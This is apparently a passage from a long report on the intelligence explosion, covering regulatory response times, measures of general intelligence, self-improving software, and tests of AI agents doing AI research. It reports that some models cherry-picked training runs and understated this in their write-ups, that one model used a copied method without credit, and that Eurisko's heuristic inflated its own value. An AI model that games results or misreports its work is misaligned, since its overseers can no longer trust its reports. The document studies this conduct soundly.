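Without such a law, governments depend on what companies choose to do. In August, OpenAI decided to slow the development of Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

People can also disagree about what the evidence shows. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches the "Critical" level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach this level in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI might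 already have crossed that threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach, might be at the Critical level. The framework is also voluntary, although EU law requires frontier companies to adopt some policy of this kind.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed that summer about whether to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page report on its models' risks and argued that it had no need to slow down as long as its safeguards held. OpenAI announced its slowdown within days. The companies have different models and safeguards, so both could be right, but a government would find it hard to judge between them from outside.

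Outsiders may not see the evidence if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Field and colleagues asked researchers whether companies would release AI capable of speeding up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy mostly mentioned the advantage over competitors and the shortage of chips, which a company can't use for customers and research at the same time. Others said that companies need revenue to satisfy investors and that secrets leak when staff change jobs.

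Competition gives a company a reason not to act even when it sees the danger. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. States have a similar problem. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could turn a modest lead in military technology into a decisive one, and that rivals who fear this could threaten or attack it first.

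The record so far supports much of this view. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without starting work on rules, and for most of that time AI was improving far more slowly than it is now. Slower progress alone wouldn't have made OpenAI disclose its October incident sooner.

But speed makes all these problems worse. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days. At today's pace, a company loses little ground in that time, but if a year's progress took five weeks, a rival that kept working would make as much progress in those 11 days as it now makes in almost four months. In the three months before Australia heard about the Medicare breach, AI would advance by more than two and a half years at today's pace. By the time experts had spent a few weeks arguing about whether a model had crossed a threshold, the company would have replaced it. Far more capable systems would also arrive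 while Congress debated who could order a shutdown.

Asked to explain OpenAI's own incidents, Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it also had internal problems to fix. Slowing AI down gives people time to agree on what evidence would justify intervening and who has the authority to do it, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

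### Where AI could speed up the response

AI might also make defence and government faster. On September 20, OpenAI's automated monitoring worked within minutes, and the delay came afterwards. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

This hope is strongest in cybersecurity, where both attack and defence consist mostly of work on computers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders an advantage because it helps them find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable tools. It also warns that this advantage may be brief. Defenders must fix the weaknesses they find, and many organisations still rely on old software they can't afford to maintain.

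Physical work is harder to accelerate. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. The order of discoveries also matters. If a model that can help design a virus arrives before good safeguards against misuse, faster progress on vaccines may come too late.

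In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse show how acceleration affects decisions by imagining that all the scientific, technological and political changes from 1925 to 2025 happened in the ten years after 1925. People would walk on the moon in 1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build it. Thirty former colonies would become independent and write constitutions within a year.

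If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

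If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore consider a second version, in which technology changes as much as it really did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have far less time to understand the same number of new developments.

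The second version is closer to what AI might do. AI could greatly accelerate mathematics and computer science, but not the hearings and votes that a law needs. An AI could write a treaty on autonomous weapons today, but the governments negotiating in Geneva would still disagree about whether it should be binding.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help a lot with such decisions, but they expect some challenges to arrive before those advisers do. They also think some agreements are possible only beforehand. For example, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will have the most advanced AI, but once one country has it, that country would have much less reason to agree. The experiment doesn't show that fast progress is worse overall, and they don't claim that it does. It also assumes that all technology speeds up, which might not happen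 even if AI research speeds up.

### Preparing instead of reacting

Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence arrives. Their proposals include a limit on how much capabilities can grow in a given period, which is also on Ord's list. If a law allowed one doubling every three months, a warning five doublings ahead would give at least 15 months. That is enough time to pass another law as quickly as California passed SB 53, but not if it took as long as New York's RAISE Act. The limit would have to become law before it was needed, and regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate. OpenAI has suggested that companies use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it is only loosely connected to a model's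 ability to break into a computer system.

Reports from companies could give governments earlier warning. Ord wants companies to report generation times, which would show how fast development was moving but not what the new models could do. Chan and colleagues also propose reports on incidents involving internal systems and on how companies oversee the AI that does their research. They suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, as nuclear and banking regulators already do at firms they oversee.

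Companies and governments could also agree in advance on conditions for continuing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Work would stop unless somebody showed that it was safe, so a disagreement about the evidence would delay the training run rather than the intervention. The company admits that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

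OpenAI has also called for shared thresholds at which every leading developer would have to show that its safeguards work. A company that stopped would then be at less of a disadvantage to its competitors, if each company could check what the others were doing. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

Emergency plans set out what to do if these measures fail. Chan and colleagues recommend separate plans for mass job losses, international instability and a loss of control over AI. They suggest that governments work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads, so that officials don't have to choose between shutting down a whole data centre and doing nothing. War games would let officials practise and could reveal problems such as two agencies each expecting the other to give the order. MacAskill and Moorhouse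 add that governments should remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI, which they may depend on in an emergency.

These measures have drawbacks, many of which their supporters acknowledge. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says that its new security requirements have caused great expense and delay. Chan and colleagues point out that slower AI progress would also delay its benefits, which could include cures for diseases. They warn that if a power to restrict research were badly designed, a government could abuse it to slow down every company except one it favoured.

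The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed criticized fixed thresholds the most. One said that the more precisely a rule defines a threshold, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a harmless model could exceed it. Some thought enforcement would require unacceptable surveillance. A former company researcher said that thresholds set too early could prevent useful work, and those set too late would not help when they were needed.

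Several of the researchers preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring, which can adapt as AI changes and cost less if the worries turn out to be wrong. But a government that receives a report still has to decide how to respond. California and New York each took about nine months to decide on a law that mainly requires companies to publish and report information.

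## General problem-solving and narrow heuristics

If a company accurately reported that its AI had become ten times better at speeding up training code, a regulator still wouldn't know whether it had become better at anything else. A gain like that can come from a heuristic, a rule or search method that works on one kind of problem. For example, processing data in smaller blocks speeds up many programs but doesn't help diagnose a patient. General problem-solving, by contrast, carries over to problems that a system's makers didn't prepare it for.

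In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes narrow systems from general ones by whether they need retraining before they can take on a new task. He also separates generality from autonomy and from intelligence, by which he means competence at mental tasks. A chess program, for example, can be extremely competent without being general. To measure how general a system is, researchers have to decide which tasks count and how much each one matters.

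### A score over all possible environments

The most ambitious answer is to count every task a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its score.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a simulated world, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
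- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Σ** adds up the results for all computable environments.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as people do when they continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

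Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 20 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and about 1/1,000,000. A specialist that earns full reward in the third and nothing in the others scores about 0.000001. A simple learner that earns half the reward in the first two and nothing in the third scores 0.078, about 80,000 times as much.

Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. It scores lower than a very basic program that records which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. The basic program can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

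Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats it as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. An environment's complexity also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to describe it. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial", although Legg and Hutter expected it to matter little for highly intelligent machines.

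A bigger problem for judging an intelligence explosion is that the score gives very little weight to the tasks people care about. An environment that takes at least 100 bits to describe has a weight below 10^−30. Even a million such tasks, which could include all of medicine and law, would add less than 10^−24 to the score. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

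### How efficiently a system learns

A person who plays excellent chess has shown a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing the game. Deep Blue's skill came from its programmers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like. (This is the same Chollet who argued against an intelligence explosion.)

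He proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Each task contributes roughly this amount:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before training, and experience is the new, relevant information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is how far the solution needed in the test differs from the simplest one that worked in training, after allowing for what the developers built in. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. He then weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

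Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, and the second has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 for the first and 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent at this task. A system that could do the task perfectly before training would score zero, because it had nothing left to generalize.

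Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalization. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible move doesn't generalize at all. An image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs generalizes locally. A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen generalizes broadly, because it has to handle situations its makers never foresaw. Humans go further and learn entirely new kinds of tasks, but even their generality has limits. People are good at finding short routes between points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

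This measure is hard to apply to frontier models because Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, and a model trained on much of the public web has very different prior knowledge from a person. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, tries to get around this with puzzles that require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is nothing more. Inefficient learning also offers little reassurance about an explosion, because a system that needed a million lifetimes of data to learn AI research could still do it.

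Both measures raise the question of which system to score. Chollet distinguishes the process that acquires a skill from the finished program that uses it, and considers only the process intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about Legg and Hutter's score. The theoretically perfect agent under that score is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with the method for training a language model rather than with the trained model.

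### Breadth compared with people

Most definitions of AGI avoid these difficulties by comparing AI with people on a range of tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose "Levels of AGI" based on how well a system performs and how broad its abilities are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a "Competent" AGI as matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Under this scheme, the Go program AlphaGo is a Virtuoso but narrow system, and the general-purpose systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging," the level below Competent.

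According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. Physical abilities make a system more general, but an AGI doesn't need them. The paper also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that dividing systems into "narrow" and "general" is too crude, and propose five degrees of generality instead.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI. It adapts tests from human psychology to measure ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5, released two years later, scored 58 percent.

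An average score can hide a serious weakness. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a score of 90 percent on processing speed would add nine points to a system's overall score even if the system couldn't store any long-term memories. A system with 90 percent on nine abilities and zero on memory would score 81 percent overall, the same as one with 81 percent on all ten. The first system might be an excellent consultant, but it could never learn a job because it wouldn't remember what it was taught.

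Breadth is still the most practical of these approaches because people can test for it, but the results depend heavily on which tests they choose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria the consultancy wrote down in August 2025 and concludes that AGI is here. It faults Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for announcing AGI without defining it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus for helping develop one definition but then arguing from ten harder requirements. Genewein and colleagues, who put AGI at roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, consider current models superhuman in many respects but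 not yet general enough.

### Whether a gain raises the capacity to improve

A system's generality and its ability to improve AI can increase separately. A model that learns nursing and tax law becomes more general, but neither skill helps it design its successor. A model that learns only to design better training experiments can do more to improve its successor while becoming hardly any more general.

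Yudkowsky's early work on "seed AI" therefore used a separate criterion: self-improvement is recursive only if it increases the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on a task. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) restates this criterion.

Yampolskiy uses much the same definition and also applies it to hardware. A system that buys more memory of the kind it already has may run better, but it hasn't become better at improving itself. To do that, it would have to invent a faster kind of memory. He also mentions Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimization", for cases where one part of a system improves a different part.

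A system may still meet this criterion if its gains shrink. Suppose the first version of an AI makes a training program 20 percent faster through easy improvements, and the second version then adds another 15 percent. A fair test would give both versions the original program and the same amount of time. If the second version makes it 50 percent faster, the AI's capacity to improve has risen.

Zhang and colleagues find that no deployed system has convincingly met the criterion. They suspect that sustained self-improvement requires a system that can simulate and evaluate its own workings. They draw an analogy with the mathematician John von Neumann's proposed threshold of complexity, above which machines could build equally or more complex machines rather than only simpler ones. The analogy is only suggestive, because AI companies already build better models without any model having a full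 description of itself. They can train a successor and test whether it works.

### Four systems that improved software

Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, is the classic attempt at a machine that improves its own methods. It stored heuristics such as "look at extreme cases" in the same format as the concepts it was studying, so it could use some heuristics to modify others. It also rated each heuristic's worth with a number. Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for the science fiction game Traveller, and won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

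Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the first victory, because he regularly went through the results and removed bad ideas. He also applied Eurisko to mathematics and chip design, so its method carried over to some extent, but he had to supply the starting concepts for each field. One heuristic gained a high worth by adding its name to the list of those responsible for valuable discoveries. Eurisko modified the rules it used to make discoveries, but it eventually stopped finding anything useful. Lenat concluded that such programs needed far more knowledge of the world, and he spent the following decades assembling that knowledge by hand in a project called Cyc.

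**Neural architecture search** automates the design of neural networks. In a well-known version from 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to design others. Their software trained each new network to recognise small images and used its accuracy as the reward for the first network. It tried 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors. Google researchers later used small images to find a network building block that also worked well on a much larger and harder image collection.

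The gain therefore carried over from one set of images to another, but it didn't compound because the resulting image classifiers couldn't design networks. This fits Yudkowsky's description of non-recursive optimization. Zhang and colleagues likewise classify architecture search as weak self-improvement, which works within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns.

**AlphaEvolve** (Novikov et al., 2025) is a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the models then build on the best versions. It sped up a kernel used to train Gemini (a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on a chip) by an average of 23 percent, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. If the whole saving came from that kernel, it had accounted for only about 5 percent of the training time.

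AlphaEvolve can work on a wide range of problems. It found better ways to schedule jobs in Google's data centres and to multiply certain matrices. Genewein and colleagues also mention that it improved circuits in production chips. But each solution is narrow, and people have to choose the problem and write an evaluator that scores answers automatically.

AlphaEvolve also comes closer to compounding than architecture search does, because a faster kernel helps train the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve uses. But the effect is small. A 1% saving on a three-month training run is less than a day, and halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loop took months.

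**The Darwin Gödel Machine** (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold, the ordinary software around a language model, but leaves the model unchanged. It writes modified copies of itself, tests them on coding problems, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The improved scaffold also worked better with other language models and with programming languages that hadn't been part of the search.

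The developers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and it ended with a lower score. This suggests that the improved agents had become better at improving agents, at least for a while. But people chose the benchmark and fixed the rule for selecting which versions to modify. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that such systems still depend on outside benchmarks and human criteria to keep improving.

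The performance of STOP, an earlier scaffold-editing system, depended on the underlying model. With GPT-4, it improved the program it used to make improvements, but with the weaker GPT-3.5, it tended to make that program worse.

| System | What improved | Who set the objective and score | Did the gain carry over? | Did it compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Heuristics and designs | Lenat and the game's rules, with worth values Eurisko could change | Partly, with new concepts from Lenat | Briefly, then stalled |
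| Architecture search | Image-recognition networks | Researchers | To other images | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Kernels, schedules and other programs | Engineers and researchers | The method did, but each solution was narrow | Slightly |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | Researchers and benchmark designers | To other models and programming languages | Somewhat, with the model fixed |

None of the four changed both its methods and its standard of success while continuing to produce useful results. Eurisko came closest to changing its standard, but this let one of its heuristics inflate its own value.

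### Many narrow skills, or the same skills at lower cost

Suppose a company builds 10,000 specialist programs and a switchboard that sends each request to the right one. If the programs cover every task on a list, a test of breadth can't distinguish the collection from a general problem-solver. Legg and Hutter wouldn't see this as a flaw, since they conclude that even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it really worked in a wide range of environments. Chollet would disagree, because the developers had done the learning.

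Unfamiliar tasks can help distinguish a general problem-solver from a collection of specialists. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm may win on a fixed set of tests, but that the ideal general learner overtakes it as the set widens. A few unfamiliar tasks aren't enough, because a collection that covered 90 percent of the tasks in a field would still pass all 20 in a random sample 12 percent of the time. And if the company's AI could write a new specialist within an hour whenever a request failed, the specialists and the process that produces them would together be a general problem-solver.

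A general system can also improve in speed or cost alone. If a company halves the cost of running a model and its answers stay exactly the same, the model hasn't learned anything. Chollet deliberately leaves computing, time and energy out of his main measure of intelligence. But the company can now run twice as many copies of the model as AI researchers on the same chips, which is the mechanism behind the models of a software intelligence explosion.

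The criteria therefore give different verdicts on the same change:

| Change | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Breadth | Capacity to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of specialist programs added | Rises very slightly | Little change | Rises | Rises only if some of them help AI research |
| Same answers at half the cost | No change | No change | No change, unless speed counts | Rises if the saving goes into AI research |
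| Same skills learned from a tenth of the data | Rises where fast learning earns more reward | Rises | No change | Probably rises |

An explosion in AI efficiency could thus begin without any increase in the range of work AI can do. Researchers would miss it if they tested only for AGI, and they couldn't tell from training costs alone whether that range was growing.

### What a forecasting question has to specify

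"Will AI become general by 2028?" is a poor forecasting question because two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about the answer. A better question has to start by specifying the system, because a bare model, an agent with tools, and a company that can retrain its models overnight have very different abilities.

A definition of general intelligence also has to specify which people are the standard and how much help the system gets. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues with a precise comparison group, the well-educated adult, but criticises it for not specifying whether prompted performance is enough. A model might solve every problem people give it but never identify one unprompted.

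The test tasks should be new to the developers as well as to the system. Chollet points out that developers can otherwise prepare for them by training the system on similar tasks or building in the solutions. The test also needs limits on time and money, and a rule for whether strength in one field can make up for failure in another.

A workable version of the question might be whether, by the end of 2028, a system will complete at least 80 percent of 400 tasks from 20 occupations as well as the median practitioner, including at least 60 percent of those in each occupation. The developers would have to freeze the system before anyone wrote the tasks, and it would get a fixed budget and the same amount of time as the practitioners. This test would measure breadth and some ability to handle new problems, but not learning efficiency or the capacity to improve.

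Capacity to improve needs a separate test. The company that handed its research to AI on January 1 could keep a copy of its January model. In December it could give the January and December models the same original training code, the same chips and three months, then compare how much each improved the code. It could also give both models unfamiliar problems in medicine and law. If the December model did far better on the code but no better on the other problems, the year's gains would have been narrow, even though efficiency had risen 27-fold.

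## Whether automated AI research needs or produces general intelligence

If the company's gains turned out to be narrow, it would have automated most of its AI research without making AI any more general. Whether this can happen depends on two questions that people often treat as one: whether an AI has to be general before it can take over AI research, and whether its research would then make AI general. Someone who expects a set of narrow research tools to build a general system would answer no to the first and yes to the second.

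### Why AI research might need broad abilities

Loosemore, who thought an explosion had to wait for a qualified AGI, would say that automated AI research needs general intelligence. The usual argument is that research includes work no fixed skill covers. If a training run goes wrong after two weeks, the cause could be a bug, a faulty chip, a bad batch of text or a real property of the new method. Someone has to judge which explanation is likely and whether to abandon a run that has already cost millions of dollars. Choosing a project also requires guessing what will still be useful in a year.

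AI research does include such work. Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) distinguishes deep improvements from shallower ones in a public contest to train NanoGPT as fast as possible. One deep improvement was Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights. It came from original research by people and cut training time by 21 percent. In another case, an AI system made a program used in the protein model AlphaFold over 15 percent faster than the best human versions. The experts who set that task said the system's strategy was similar to the best human ones, but "executed better".

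Whether deep work requires *general* intelligence is less clear. A chess grandmaster judges unfamiliar positions extremely well, but this doesn't help her run a hospital. Judgment in AI research could be similar, and an AI might acquire it from the records of millions of experiments without learning anything about law. The argument shows that an AI researcher has to be broad within AI research, but not that it has to be as broad as an educated adult.

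### Automation by specialised services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the best-known case that AI research doesn't need a general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he breaks AI development into tasks: collecting data, designing networks, training them and testing the results. He argues that specialised software can take over these tasks one at a time, and that better software for one task helps with the others. AI development can then speed itself up, even though no single system understands the whole process or rewrites itself.

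Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". One of these services develops new ones, so if a hospital needs a program that reads X-rays, that service builds it. The collection as a whole is general, as it was for the company whose AI could write a new specialist whenever a request failed. Drexler therefore concludes that automated AI research doesn't need general intelligence but does produce it.

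Chan and colleagues give practical reasons to expect AI to take over AI research before most other work. The research is mostly digital, and much of it has clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own workflows better than anyone else's, and automating the research would give them a large advantage over competitors.

Drexler's claim that the work is digital holds up well, but his claim that it has clear measures of success is only partly true. A program can time a piece of code or count correct answers, but it can't score whether a question was worth asking. His assumption that the tasks can be separated cleanly is also doubtful, because the person who designs a network often has to understand why the last one failed its tests. In his account, people still set the goals and decide what to develop. His argument therefore explains well how narrow systems could do most of the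 work, but it is weaker as an account of research without people.

Companies have also taken a different route from the one Drexler described. Research agents at Anthropic and OpenAI run on general-purpose language models, which can also discuss legal contracts or medical symptoms. Their abilities are already broad but uneven. The first practical question is now whether the models are good enough at the open-ended parts of research.

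The companies' own figures don't settle this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI sorts its coding agents' activity into six phases of research, one of which is choosing research directions. This shows which phases the agents work in, but not whether they choose directions well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says that people make a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, but those could be the decisions that matter most.

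### Research with a score

Agents do very well at research when a program can score the result. Anthropic's agents far outperformed two people at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and they always had a score to improve. In August, Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Locus, a research system from the startup Intology, had scored 44.7 percent on PostTrainBench, which measures how much an AI can improve an existing open model through post-training. Locus outscored every other agent and beat the human baseline when it had far more computing power.

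The AI company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access compete to train NanoGPT quickly. The better models chose better experiments and were less easily misled by noisy results, so they were doing more than trying changes at random. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something already in the research literature.

### Rediscovering a method

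Epoch AI tested whether agents could find a new method by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were asked to invent a post-training technique as good as a recently published one they had never seen. Each model had to come up with ideas, implement them and analyse the results, with 3,000 hours of GPU time (time on the chips that train AI models) and no internet access.

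The human technique comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may receive only a signal that it failed. With this technique, the model also receives feedback such as the error message. It then uses that feedback to reassess each part of its original attempt and trains on the reassessment.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and over a similar training time it achieved only 15 percent. Owen (2026), the full report on the experiment, gives a figure of 2 percent for Fable 5, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

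Both models had made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, score about one and a half points too high. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. A company that relied on these models would have to check their work carefully, which would use up some of the time they save.

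Newer models that were probably trained on the paper did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra based its method on a partial copy of the human technique without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique and stopped after several failed experiments. This suggests that coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

### Two unpublished papers

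The other experiment gave agents a question instead of a score to beat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the agents' answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that the tabular data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for.

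Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model, separate credits for experiments and full internet access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request to make the writing clearer. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

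The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few methods, failed to find a detector, and concluded that there was no signal to detect, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

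The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had mostly the same problems, though that agent used up its budget in two days.

The reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsh. The researchers who ran the study disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Neither bias explains why the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, or why both papers broke the conference's page limit. However, the study covered only two questions, which is a very small sample.

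The results also come from models that companies have since replaced. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Epoch's 2 percent may be a poor guide to how an unrestricted version would perform. Because GPT-6 Astra had probably read the paper, Epoch's test couldn't show whether the model would have found the method on its own.

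The experiments' implications for an intelligence explosion depend on how much AI progress needs open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know. If most progress comes from scaling up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, as Favaro and Clark argue, these agents could already do a lot of it. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. If progress depends on ideas like Muon, these agents would soon become a bottleneck, because they drop their best ideas within hours.

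### When AI improves only part of the process

A formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows why growth spurts end if AI can improve only one part of the process. Suppose training a model requires two kinds of computation with efficiencies A1 and A2. The computing costs add up, so overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If A1 and A2 both start at 1, then 1/A is 2 and A is one half. Now let AI improve only A2.

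| A2 | Overall efficiency, A | Gain since the start | Share of computing that the second part still uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | None | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33-fold | 33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82-fold | 9% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98-fold | 1% |
| Infinite | 1 | 2-fold | 0% |

Even infinite progress on the second part only doubles overall efficiency. As the last column shows, a 1 percent improvement in A2 raises A by about half a percent at the start, but by only a hundredth of a percent once A2 has reached 100. The feedback loop weakens in the same way, because better algorithms in the second part hardly make the next AI more capable.

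Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making finished models run faster. Testing a new network design takes many more, because researchers have to train a model to see whether the design works. Some of the easy improvements are also limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

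A narrow AI system can start a burst of progress in AI research. To sustain it, AI has to get good at whatever is still slowing the research, and each new bottleneck may require a different skill. A self-sustaining acceleration would therefore require a broad range of AI research skills, but not skills in unrelated fields such as nursing or tax law.

### Narrow capability in the loop, broad capability outside it

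For the second question, Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities in two. Narrow capability helps improve AI algorithms, and broad capability does the rest of the economy's work. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. Efficiency accelerates by itself if the loops are strong enough:

direct loop + loop through narrow capability > 1

This is the same threshold as before, and it doesn't depend on broad capability. Efficiency could therefore accelerate while AI improved only slowly at everything else.

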